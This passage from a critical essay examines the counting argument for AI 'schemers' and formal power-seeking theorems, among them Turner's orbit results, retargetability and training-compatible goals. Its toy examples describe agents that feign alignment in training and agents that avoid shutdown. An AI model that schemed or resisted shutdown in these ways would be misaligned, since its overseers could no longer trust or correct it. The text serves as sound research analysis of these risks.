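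Carlsmith's own reply is that training's preference for networks that generalize is evidence about schemers only if schemers share whatever training disfavours in networks that overfit. It isn't obvious that they do, because a network that overfits fails on new examples, while a schemer does well on them because good behaviour serves its plan. Suppose, similarly, that Bob's city has many more cinemas than golf courses, and we learn that he went golfing. Counting would have misled us about his afternoon, but we would still know very little about where he eats.

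Others reply that networks avoid overfitting only because researchers worked hard to find methods that prevent it, so someone without those methods should have expected overfitting. This doesn't justify counting functions, because a training method succeeds by making some functions far more likely than others. But while researchers could detect overfitting by testing networks on held-out data and then try something else, a schemer would pass that test. Researchers might therefore have to prevent scheming without a reliable way to measure it.

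### Functions, parameters, programs and goals

| What to count | Reason to count it | Where the count fails |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | They describe behaviour directly, and a finite list of inputs gives a definite number of them | Equal weights predict overfitting |
| Parameter settings | Training adjusts them, and the random values that a network starts with supply a natural set of weights | Training may not pick among them at random, and nobody knows which settings would scheme |
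| Programs | Equal weights favour short rules, which helps explain why networks generalize | The result depends on the programming language, and length ignores running time |
| Goals | The argument is about them | There is no agreed list, and a model may not store its goal separately |

A list of goals can be as long as anyone likes. "Make paperclips" is one entry, but so are "make red paperclips" and "make paperclips on Tuesdays", and the same trick lengthens the list of harmless goals. (The theorems about power-seeking avoid listing goals in words by swapping rewards among states.)

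Parameter settings are the best candidate for what to count because they are what training changes. The correct weight for each setting is the probability that training ends there, and equal weights are just one of many hypotheses about those probabilities.

### What training favours

Carlsmith summarizes a simple model of these weights proposed by Chris Mingard and colleagues. The model is a random draw from the distribution used to set networks' initial parameters, restricted to settings that perform as well in training as the trained network does. They found that in some cases this is a decent approximation of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which reduces a network's errors in many small steps. However, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that the argument needs strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide networks,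 and doesn't directly apply to practical networks.

In 2025 Mingard and colleagues studied Boolean functions like the parcel rules and found that networks with random parameters are strongly biased towards functions with short descriptions. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a philosophical critique, replies that any method of prediction favours short descriptions in some language. The finding is therefore informative only because the researchers specified how they measured length, and a bias towards simplicity on that measure may not apply to goals.

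An experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023) shows how training can produce the wrong goal and how a small change in the data can correct it. They trained an agent in a video game where a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. When they moved the coin to random places in a couple of per cent of the training episodes, the agent learned to collect it. Huge numbers of bizarre rules would also have fitted the new data, but training produced none of them. However, the agent had no information about its own training, so it couldn't have schemed.

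Newer work explains part of this preference for sensible rules. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network with D layers and W units in each layer, and draw its parameters uniformly from all the settings that fit n training examples. Suppose a smaller network, with d layers of w units, could also represent the true pattern in the data. They prove that the large network's error rate on new examples is then very likely to be at most about

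wdWD / n,

leaving out constants and logarithms. Doubling W doubles this bound, although it roughly quadruples the number of parameters. The reason is much the same as with the 10-bit programs. A large network can contain the small one in an enormous number of ways, because many of its other parameters can vary with little effect on the output.

So the principle of indifference gives a false prediction when applied to functions and a true one when applied to parameters. This counts against Belrose and Pope's complete rejection of the principle, but it also shows that the prediction depends mostly on what is counted. The theorem gives no reason to think scheming is unlikely, because it bounds errors only on new examples from the same source as the training data, and a schemer would make very few errors on those.

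Pakman and colleagues compared random selection with gradient descent in small image classifiers whose parameters could only be +1 or −1. Guessing parameters until a network fitted the data would have taken far too long. They instead used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many of the perfectly fitting networks reach each level of accuracy on new images. These are the results for their basic network on handwritten digits:

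| Training images | Accuracy of a typical fitting network | Average accuracy after gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap generally shrank as the data grew, though for a deeper network it rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. Counting parameter settings explains much of why these trained networks generalize, but gradient descent has a further bias that the count doesn't capture. Large models with continuous parameters could behave differently.

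The result of training can also depend on the network's random initial state. According to *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), gradient descent with small steps can fit the data perfectly and still retain much of that state, so two runs on the same data could end with different rules, and perhaps different goals.

It is also unclear whether gradient descent is biased towards simplicity. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) separates two steps in the usual explanation. The first identifies a bias, for example that gradient descent in linear models tends to find solutions with a small norm (roughly, small parameters overall). The second interprets this as a bias towards simplicity. Evidence for the first step doesn't establish the second, and an argument that schemers have simpler goals needs both.

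### When a simpler solution beats a more accurate one

A bias towards simplicity might help or hurt. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, show how it could hurt even if the data single out the intended behaviour as the best solution. They use singular learning theory, which studies how Bayesian inference chooses between regions of a network's parameter space. Let the simple solution have an average loss that is higher by a, where loss measures how badly a solution fits each training example. Let the accurate solution have a complexity that is higher by b. The measure of complexity, called the local learning coefficient, is lower for solutions whose parameters can vary more without increasing the loss. After n examples, leaving out smaller terms,

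log(probability of simple solution / probability of accurate solution) = b log n − an.

The simple solution is more likely as long as n / log n is less than b/a. If a is 0.01 and b is 20, the accurate solution becomes more likely after about 20,000 examples.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that human values involve so many edge cases and distinctions that a misaligned shortcut could easily be simpler than the intended behaviour. That is plausible, but the formula only shows what would follow if it were true. They also acknowledge that gradient descent does not necessarily find the parameters that Bayesian inference favours. Much as the theory would suggest, small language-model-style networks in one experiment they discuss first approached a simpler solution, which generalized, and later settled on a more complex one, which memorized its training examples.

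If a schemer and an aligned model behave identically in training, they have the same loss, so a is 0 and more data of the same kind never gives the aligned model an advantage for accuracy. The odds then favour whichever model is simpler by nᵇ to one. With a million examples and b = 1, that is a million to one.

### The argument with explicit weights

If we write out the weights, the counting argument becomes a calculation:

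odds of a schemer = (number of schemers / number of non-schemers) × (average weight of a schemer / average weight of a non-schemer).

The parcel rules work the same way. There are three unintended rules for every intended one, but their average weight is 5/3, compared with 32 for an intended rule, so the odds of an unintended rule are 3 × (5/3)/32 = 5/32. Counting gives us only the first factor, the ratio of numbers. Even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemers for every non-schemer, training would be unlikely to produce a schemer if it favoured each non-schemer by a factor of 2¹²⁰.

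Schemers can have simpler goals, which is the main reason to think the weights favour them. Carlsmith doubts this matters much. Suppose a model uses 1% of its capacity to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up about a millionth of its capacity, so a simpler goal saves very little. The saving may be smaller still, because a capable model has to understand what its developers want whether or not it shares their goal. A schemer also has to do extra reasoning, such as working out whether now is a good time to act, which could reduce its reward.

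Belrose and Pope add two reasons to think that training disfavours schemers. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would be poor at long chains of reasoning. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly in response to subtle signs that it can get away with scheming. The first reason is much weaker now that models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The second is more persuasive, but developers also train models to respond to small details, and a single word can rightly change an answer completely.

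*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) concludes that the counting argument provides roughly no evidence for scheming. This is close to correct for the strict argument, whose verdict is "weakened" because it depends on equal weights that nobody has justified. The verdict on the hazy argument is "relocated". It still gives us a reason to take scheming seriously while we know little about the weights, but how seriously depends on what training favours. Belrose and Pope go much further and put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. A number that low would need strong evidence that training favours non-schemers, and refuting an argument for schemers doesn't provide it.

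Researchers can measure these weights in small cases. They could train a network on the six kinds of parcel a thousand times, from different random starting points, and record how often it learns each of the four rules. Doing the same for scheming would be much harder, because researchers would need to identify a model's goal even when the model has a reason to hide it.

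## What "most goals" means in the power-seeking theorems

The claim that power is useful for most goals, like the claim that most goals lead to scheming, requires someone to specify what "most" means. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that some instrumental values would help an agent achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Just before this, Bostrom makes the stronger claim that almost any intelligent agent is likely to pursue them.

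Bostrom's first example is self-preservation. An agent with a goal for the future can often do more to achieve it if it still exists then, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival itself. Exceptions are hard to think of, but the goals that come to mind may be an unusual sample.

### Resources in places an agent doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an early formal model that doesn't count goals. The model divides the universe into regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of the values of the regions' final states. The agent can use resources from one region to do more in the others. Suppose the best outcome it can achieve elsewhere is worth 10 without a certain region's resources and 14 with them, and collecting them uses up nothing permanently. If the region's own state can't change the agent's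 utility by 4 or more, every optimal strategy takes resources from that region, which could harm people living there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that most agents will have a strong incentive to collect such resources. But their theorem applies to one utility function at a time and doesn't show what proportion of possible utility functions meet its conditions, so "most" is still as informal as it was in Bostrom's thesis.

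### Power as average attainable value

In *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, Turner (2019) counted goals by representing them as reward functions in a Markov decision process. Turner and four coauthors rewrote the paper in 2021 as *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which contains the theorems people now usually cite.

The paper treats power as the ability to achieve goals in general. Let R be a reward function, and let γ be the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 by which rewards shrink for each step of delay. An agent with γ close to 1 is patient. V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts in state s. The power of s is then

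POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ],

where E is the average over some probability distribution of reward functions.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s, so nothing it does next can change that reward. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). This sum grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the formula multiplies by (1 − γ)/γ to turn the total into a weighted average.

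Suppose the delivery robot's moves now always succeed, and going left from the hall switches it off for good. Going right still takes it through the corridor to either the office or the laboratory, where it stays. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single reward. The corridor has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two rewards.

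An agent's patience can affect which of two states has more power. Suppose a second corridor leads to three rooms but takes one step longer. Its power is (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, which is higher than 2/3 only if γ is above 2/3. More generally, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* concludes that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals, which may limit how well instrumental convergence predicts behaviour.

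### Turner's correction

The 2019 paper ended with a theorem that seemed to link power to what most agents do. Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out a problem with Turner's interpretation of it, and Turner published a correction, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, that December.

The theorem divided a state's power into contributions from the different paths an agent could take. A path's contribution is the probability that it is optimal multiplied by its average reward when it is optimal. For a very patient robot in the hall, each of the three final states is best with probability 1/3 and then has an average reward of 3/4, so each contributes 1/4. The office and the laboratory together contribute 1/2, twice as much as being off, and one of them is also twice as likely to be the best final state. But we needed those probabilities to calculate the contributions, so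 the contributions can't be independent evidence for them. Turner called the relationship "a bit tautological". The proofs were correct as far as Turner knew, but they supported less than the original post had suggested.

The correction also explains why agents don't always head for the most powerful state. Power is an average over many goals, but an agent has only one, and it gains nothing from options that serve only other goals. Suppose a student can go straight to college, which leads to two careers, or to a trade school, which leads to a third career and still allows college afterwards. Only the careers have rewards, which are again independent random numbers between 0 and 1. For a very patient student, trade school has a power of 3/4, because all three careers remain possible, while college has a power of 2/3. But two-thirds of the time, the best career is one that needs college, and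 trade school would only delay it. So for most goals, the less powerful state is the better choice. The 2021 paper gives an abstract environment with the same figures.

### Counting within an orbit

In 2019 Turner assumed that every state's reward came independently from the same probability distribution. The 2021 theorems don't require this assumption. They apply to the orbit of any reward function, which is the set of all reward functions we can get from it by swapping rewards among states.

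Suppose the robot cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, so the rewards it earns on the way to a final state don't count. There are six ways to give rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the final states:

| Off | Office | Laboratory | Best choice in the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Corridor |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Corridor |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Corridor |
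| 1 | 2 | 3 | Corridor |

Four of the six reward functions favour the corridor. The full orbit also includes those made by swapping rewards with the hall and the corridor, for a total of 120 reward functions if all five states have different rewards. Two-thirds of these still favour the corridor, because each final state is the best of the three equally often.

To define "most", let f and g be two quantities that depend on the reward function, such as the powers of two states. Then f ≥ₘₒₛₜ g means that in every orbit,

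(number of reward functions with f > g) ≥ (number of reward functions with f < g).

This is weaker than the usual meaning of "most" because it allows ties. The inequality still holds if half of an orbit favours each side, or if none of it favours either. The paper therefore also proves that the reverse inequality fails under certain conditions, in which case at least one orbit has a real majority.

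The definition also covers uncertainty about the agent's goal. In that case, we start with a probability distribution over reward functions and swap the states throughout it. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, swapping states leaves the distribution over reward functions unchanged. Its orbit then has only one member, so the inequality must hold for that member.

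Every member of an orbit counts equally, so the theorems still rely on the principle of indifference.

### The two theorems

The first theorem compares the futures available from different states. For any policy, we can record how much discounted time the agent spends in each state. Let F(s) be the set of these records over all policies when the agent starts in s. F(s) contains a copy of F(t) if we can swap some pairs of states so that every record in F(t) becomes a record in F(s).

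Suppose a hall has two passages of equal length. The left one leads only to a kitchen, while the right one leads to an office or a laboratory. If we swap the two passages, and swap the kitchen with the office, the only future on the left becomes one of the futures on the right. The right passage therefore contains a copy of the left one, plus an extra option.

The theorem has two parts, which both hold for every discount rate:

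- If F(s) contains a copy of F(t), then POWER(s, γ) ≥ₘₒₛₜ POWER(t, γ).
- If the futures that begin with action a contain a copy of those that begin with action b, then P(a is optimal) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(b is optimal). This part also requires that the agent can't reach the states beyond a and b by starting with a different action.

The proof of the second part pairs up reward functions. If a reward function makes it strictly better to go left, swapping its rewards in the same way as the states produces one that favours going right. After the swap, the right-hand side has a future worth as much as the kitchen route was before, and the kitchen route is worth only what the office route was before, which was less. Each reward function that favours the left therefore has its own partner that favours the right, so those that favour the left can't be in the majority.

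This theorem doesn't apply to the robot with the off switch. The robot can switch off in one step but needs two to reach the office, so no swap makes the records match. An impatient robot may prefer to switch off. Suppose γ is 0.5, and the five states have rewards of 10, 9, 7, 0 and 0. There are 60 ways to assign these rewards, and switching off is the better choice in 32 of them. This is because half of the total weight falls on the first step, which the robot has to spend in the corridor if it goes right.

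The second theorem avoids this problem by considering only average reward, so that it doesn't matter how long the agent takes to get somewhere. Let D and D′ be two sets of long-run outcomes, such as staying in a particular room forever. If D contains a copy of D′, and the other outcomes worth choosing share no states with either set, then

P(an outcome in D is optimal) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(an outcome in D′ is optimal).

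The options of going to the office or the laboratory include a copy of the option of being off, so at least half of the reward functions in every orbit, leaving out ties, favour ending up in one of those two places. More generally, Turner and colleagues show that agents which maximize average reward tend not to end up in any one final state when others are available. Models often represent shutdown as a single final state, so in those models most reward functions favour avoiding it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even when they are unrelated to the game's usual score.

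The majority can be much larger than the theorem guarantees. If the corridor led to 999 final states, and only one final state had the highest reward, one assignment in a thousand would favour switching off. The 2021 paper leaves open how the majority grows in general.

### Premises the informal claim did not state

| Premise | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| The environment is an MDP with finitely many states, and the agent observes its state fully | A robot that can't tell which rooms are locked |
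| Rewards depend on states | A robot that values a particular sequence of movements |
| The agent behaves optimally | A robot that hasn't discovered the laboratory |
| Swapping states makes one set of futures match part of another exactly | Two similar routes with slightly different chances of failure |
| Every reward function in an orbit counts equally | Designers who deliberately reward switching off on request |

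The assumption that agents behave optimally can give strange results. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which two final states can each be reached by only one action out of 10 to the power 10¹⁰. Both count as available options under the theorems, although an agent that learned by trial and error would almost certainly never find them. The paper suggests instead measuring power by the best policies an agent knows about.

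Equal weights matter even more for a forecast, because the majority disappears if designers usually choose reward functions that make shutdown the best outcome. The 2021 paper acknowledges that designers try to choose good reward functions, but says it may be hard to find ones that don't reward harmful power-seeking. The theorems don't show that such functions are hard to find, although they may be.

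### How many states to draw

The result can also depend on how finely we divide the states. Suppose the robot can display one of four messages when it switches off, and we treat each message as a separate final state. There are now four ways to be off and only two rooms, so two-thirds of the assignments favour switching off. Thorstad criticizes the theorems with a larger example of this kind, in which a network of harmless dream states replaces shutdown.

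In *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, Turner argues that such choices aren't subjective. Designers decide what the agent observes and which actions it can take, and these decisions, together with how the environment works, determine the states. For example, if an agent playing Pac-Man sees the same screen every time the game ends, no reward function based on what it sees can distinguish one "game over" from another. It is therefore false that "game over" is 5 googolplex different states. If it were, most reward functions would favour dying immediately.

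A commenter replies that the subjective choice has only moved to the agent's design. Turner accepts that designers could build agents for the same task in different ways, but finds it plausible that this won't change the results much in practice. The number of states is a fact about the agent once somebody has built it, but anyone using the theorems to forecast its behaviour before then has to guess how it will represent the world.

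The choice has a particularly large effect if the states record everything the agent has done. The same post quotes an example in which a student records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, two different sequences of actions can never lead to the same state, so a diagram of the states is a tree. Suppose the tree has the same number of branches at every point, and every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Then all the states the agent could reach at a given step have equal power, because the trees ahead of them are identical.

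For instance, suppose the robot chooses between two buttons ten times, and its log keeps recording these choices even if the first choice switches it off. There are 1,024 possible logs, and half begin with the robot switching off. If the robot's long-run reward depends on the whole log, the best log is equally likely to begin either way, so avoiding shutdown is no longer optimal for most goals.

Turner agrees that there is no instrumental convergence in such an environment. In a tree like this, nothing can take options away from the agent, so it loses nothing by being switched off. If the agent stopped making choices once it was off, that side would have fewer branches and the two sides would no longer have equal power.

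The commenter who raised the example objects that a sales chatbot could have a full record of its messages as part of its state and still make the most money by taking control of other computers. Turner replies that this is a claim about one reward function, whereas instrumental convergence is about most of them. The commenter answers that real reward functions aren't a uniform random sample, and that simpler ones are probably more likely. I think this point matters more for forecasting. Almost every randomly chosen reward function over logs would reward an arbitrary sequence of button presses, which nobody would build a robot to produce. Weighting all reward functions equally is clearly a bad model of real goals in that case, but we also need a reason to trust it when the states are less detailed.

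### What the theorems established

Some researchers had objected that talk of power-seeking AI is anthropomorphic, because machines needn't share human urges for power. The theorems answer this objection well. The robot that avoids its off switch in four cases out of six does so because of how the building is laid out and where the rewards are, not because it has an urge to survive. Unlike the 2019 result, the theorems have conditions we can check from a diagram of the environment, without first working out which policies are optimal.

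The theorems establish much less about harm to people, since an agent can seek power just by walking into a corridor, which takes nothing from anyone. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, and say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power means disempowering others.

The claim that keeping options open serves most goals therefore counts as "strengthened", for environments with the right symmetries and for this definition of "most". Bostrom's further claim, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power, counts as "relocated", because it now depends on which reward functions developers are likely to give their systems, how those systems represent the world, and how close their behaviour comes to optimal.

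## From optimal policies to trained agents

Real agents are rarely optimal, because they make mistakes, learn from limited experience, and settle for plans that are good enough. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* left the extension of its theory to learned policies for future work. When a theorem depends on an idealization like optimality, the next step is to drop that assumption and see how much of the result still holds.

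### Agents that settle for good enough

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, treat a decision procedure as a function that takes a parameter θ, such as a reward function, and gives the probability of each outcome. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if some permutation of the parameter's entries turns every θ that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. It is n-retargetable if n permutations do this and no two of them ever produce the same parameter.

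The theorem is that in every orbit of an n-retargetable procedure,

(number of parameters that favour B) ≥ n × (number that favour A).

The proof pairs each parameter that favours A with n parameters that favour B, and no two parameters that favour A share a partner. This also shows how the majority grows, which the 2021 paper left open. If one side offers 500 copies of the other side's options, at least 500 times as many reward functions favour it as favour the other.

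The theorem doesn't require optimality, so it also covers a satisficer, an agent that picks at random among the outcomes worth at least some threshold. Suppose the delivery robot can end up switched off, in the office or in the laboratory, and these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in one of the six possible orders.

| Threshold | Orders that favour the corridor | Orders that favour switching off | Ties |
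|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 7, only the best outcome is good enough, so the robot behaves optimally. With a threshold of 3, it picks between the outcomes worth 10 and 5. If being off is worth 0, it always takes the corridor, and otherwise it takes the corridor half the time. With a threshold of 0, it accepts anything, and two of the three outcomes are beyond the corridor. In every row, the chance of taking the corridor, averaged over the six orders, is 2/3. (A caption in Turner and Tadepalli's paper gives two-thirds as the share of orders that strictly favour the larger set at a threshold of 3, but their own figures give one-third. The theorem still holds, because no order favours the smaller set.)

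Making an agent less ambitious therefore doesn't remove the tendency to keep options open. The theorem also covers agents that minimize utility, and any other decision procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. Dropping the assumption of optimality strengthens the claim that keeping options open serves most goals.

However, the procedure has to select outcomes, not just movements. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish turning a steering wheel at random from driving to a random destination. A robot in the hall that tosses a coin to choose its next move switches off half the time, while one that picks a final state at random and goes there does so only a third of the time.

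### When training can't find the outcome

For a trained agent, the decision procedure is the whole training process, which takes a reward function and produces a policy. This process is retargetable if swapping rewards changes which outcomes the trained agents reach. Retargetability is much harder to check here than for a satisficer, because nobody can calculate how likely a large network is to learn each possible policy, and during training the agent may never find the outcomes that the new rewards favour.

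Turner and Tadepalli's example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a temple and collects items such as keys and swords. An early deep learning algorithm, DQN, can't train an agent to leave the first room. No reward for items elsewhere can change this, because the agent never reaches them. With an algorithm that explores several rooms, swapping the rewards for keys and swords could make the trained agent leave to get a sword instead of staying for a key.

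Partial exploration can remove the majority. If the laboratory door sticks and the robot never gets through it during training, the robot learns to choose the better of being off and going to the office. Each is better in three of the six orders.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, because people want methods that work for many tasks. This seems likely, and it suggests that the tendency to seek power might not appear until training becomes good enough. But this flexibility also helps developers who know what they want, and Turner and Tadepalli agree that their results needn't be worrying if the AI's goals are aligned with human interests.

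### Goals that fit the training data

Even a well-chosen reward function may not become the agent's goal. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore count goals instead of training rewards. Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any function in this set.

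Suppose a robot trained in one building moves to another, where it can switch off or go to any of nine rooms and stay there. It receives the reward for shutdown only once, but receives a room's reward at every step it stays there. With a discount rate of 0.9, staying in a room is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times the room's reward.

1. If switching off is optimal, its reward must be at least ten times that of any room.
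2. Swapping its reward with a room's makes staying in that room better than switching off.
3. The robot never visited these states in training, so the new reward function still fits the training data.
4. There are nine such swaps, so at least nine-tenths of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

In general, with n states that the agent can revisit often enough, the proportion is at least n/(n + 1). Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative and that the agent can't return to any state it saw in training. The shutdown state must also not have appeared in training. If developers had switched the robot off during training, the data would constrain the reward for being off, and a swap might produce a goal that no longer fits that data.

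The assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely is the weakest part of the argument. Krakovna and Kramar illustrate their goal set with the coin-collecting video game that Langosco and colleagues used. Strictly, the set for that game includes goals that assign any rewards to levels where the coin has moved. An agent with a goal picked uniformly at random from the set would probably do something arbitrary on those levels, but the trained agent still ran to the end of the level.

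Researchers could test the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely by training many agents on the same tasks, then moving them to new buildings that each have an off switch but differ in their number of rooms. If the assumption holds, at least two-thirds of the agents should avoid shutdown when there are two rooms, and at least nine-tenths when there are nine. Much lower figures would count against either the assumption or the idea that the agents have learned goals. Until someone has such results, the verdict for trained agents is "relocated", because the claim depends on how training extends goals to unfamiliar situations.

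### From useful to catastrophic

Forecasting catastrophe requires what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents are likely to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. This goes further than claiming that power is useful and that many agents will pursue it. Thorstad doubts that the theorems support this stronger claim.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who are sympathetic to the general point, compare AI systems to nation-states. A state that seeks power needn't destroy all its competitors, because it may care at least a little about their people.

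Thorstad makes three objections to the theorems. The first, premise shifting, is that the theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, not disempowering people. Avoiding shutdown helps explain why people might fail to stop an AI that was already trying to take over, but not why it would try. An agent could also want power, in the theorems' sense, to save whales. This objection is correct, but shutdown avoidance would still matter because switching a system off is the obvious remedy when its goals turn out to be bad.

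The next objection, threat durability, is that a serious threat shouldn't have an easy fix. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. Suppose the robot can choose between the office, the laboratory and a Dreamland with three connected states, and can stay in whichever state it likes best. If the five states have different rewards, the best is in Dreamland in 72 of the 120 possible rankings, or 3/5, compared with 1/3 for a single off state.

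If most agents would enter Dreamland, developers could avoid the danger by offering them that option. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that the dream states are similar and value them equally, then counting states was the wrong method. In the example, giving all three dream states the same reward leaves only three values to arrange, and the proportion falls back to 1/3.

Defenders of the theorems should accept that such an agent would treat the dream states alike. They can reply that most useful goals concern the world outside the agent, where the office and the laboratory differ but counting different sheep changes nothing. This is a reasonable argument, but it depends on a claim about what agents will care about that isn't part of the theorems.

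Thorstad's remaining objection is that the permutations are motivationally inert, meaning that they don't tell us how a given agent will behave. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the values would produce a robber, but this person could not easily have turned out that way. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, three-quarters of the permutations now favour a crime, but the person is no more likely to commit one.

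Krakovna and Kramar offer a partial reply by modelling training and considering only swaps that fit the data. But people aren't equally likely to acquire any set of values that fits their upbringing, and the same may be true of AI systems. Thorstad expects capable systems to learn human values fairly well, and reports that GPT-4o refused, for sensible moral reasons, when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research.

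That answer is good evidence that the model understands what people want, but much weaker evidence of what would motivate an agent with an opportunity to gain power. Thorstad (2024) separates moral understanding from moral motivation in an earlier version of the argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, and holds that anyone who predicts a lack of motivation has to argue for it. This is a fair criticism of the theorems, but it doesn't give developers a reason to assume that an agent will be morally motivated.

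### What follows from ignorance about desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are random, and asks what we could then predict. Gallow assigns each possible world an independent random value. The distributions of these values are all symmetric around the same mean.

In any one-off decision, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either of two acts. If we measure each world's value from the average, reversing the sign of every value gives an equally likely set of desires and reverses which act has the higher expected utility. Each set of desires that favours one act therefore has an equally likely counterpart that favours the other. With n acts to choose from, the agent chooses each with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three acts.

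Gallow does find three biases:

- **Leaving less to chance.** The expected utility of a gamble is an average over several worlds, and averages vary less than single values. When there are at least three acts, one with a certain result is therefore more likely to be the best (and also more likely to be the worst). Gallow's proof assumes that the values follow a normal distribution.
- **Having more choices later.** Suppose an agent sees five prizes on successive days and may take only one. If all the values have the same distribution, the first prize is the best only a fifth of the time, so the agent waits with probability 4/5.
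- **Keeping its desires.** Suppose an agent can keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that makes it choose the first. This gives three possible worlds, two of which involve keeping its desires. If their values have the same distribution, one of those two is the best with probability 2/3.

These biases are much weaker than Bostrom's thesis, and they may not favour survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. More plans begin with roulette, so the bias towards keeping future choices open makes the agent more likely to play. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* also disputes the bias towards keeping desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

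The roulette result depends on letting the agent care about how it reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. Gallow defends this by pointing out that real agents might have such desires. But an agent that developers trained to produce results would probably care much less about how it produces them than an agent with random desires would. Gallow accepts that training for a task may make a desire to do that task more likely but sets the point aside, although a forecast about trained systems needs to account for it.

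### Four definitions of power

Christian Tarsney replies to Gallow and Thorstad in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, but only on the premise that power is useful for most goals. In his model, an agent that maximizes expected utility faces a decision tree with at least three possible outcomes. Its utility function is random, subject to only three conditions: swapping utilities among outcomes doesn't change the probabilities, no range of utility functions has zero probability, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't require the utilities to be independent.

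A goal is weakly convergent if a random agent choosing between two options is at least as likely to pick the one that ranks higher on that goal as the one that ranks lower. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to pick the higher-ranked option, and absolutely convergent if the agent picks it with probability 1. Each position in the tree gives the agent a set of lotteries it can bring about, and Tarsney compares these sets in four ways.

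| Definition | One position gives more power than another if its lotteries | Strongest convergence proved |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | include all of the other's, and more | Strict (Proposition 1) |
| Interiority | surround all of the other's, with room to improve in every direction | Absolute (Proposition 2) |
| Permuted inclusion | include all of the other's after a relabelling of outcomes, and more | Weak (Proposition 3) |
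| Permuted interiority | surround all of the other's after a relabelling | Strict (Proposition 4) |

To illustrate inclusion, suppose a robot can accept either a one-way trip to the office or a key that lets it go to the office or the laboratory. Assume it is never indifferent between the rooms. Half the time it prefers the laboratory and takes the key. Otherwise it prefers the office, so the two offers are equally good and it picks at random. Overall, it takes the key with probability 3/4.

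Interiority gives a stronger result because the agent can always improve on the best lottery in the smaller set by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. So any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will accept some small risk to gain power. Money or computing power might have roughly this effect if it raised the chance of success at anything. Permuted inclusion gives a weaker result because it may add only lotteries that no agent needs.

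Tarsney assumes that an agent could stay alive, do nothing, and get the same results as if it had died, so survival only adds options. Gallow would count being idle and being dead as different worlds, and a random agent might prefer either. Tarsney's assumption seems better for an agent that cares about the outside world. But choosing between these views means choosing what utility may depend on, which we can't settle with a theorem. The same choice determined whether maximizing utility meant being goal-directed.

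No definition of power can rank every pair of options. Suppose there are four outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. A second option lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

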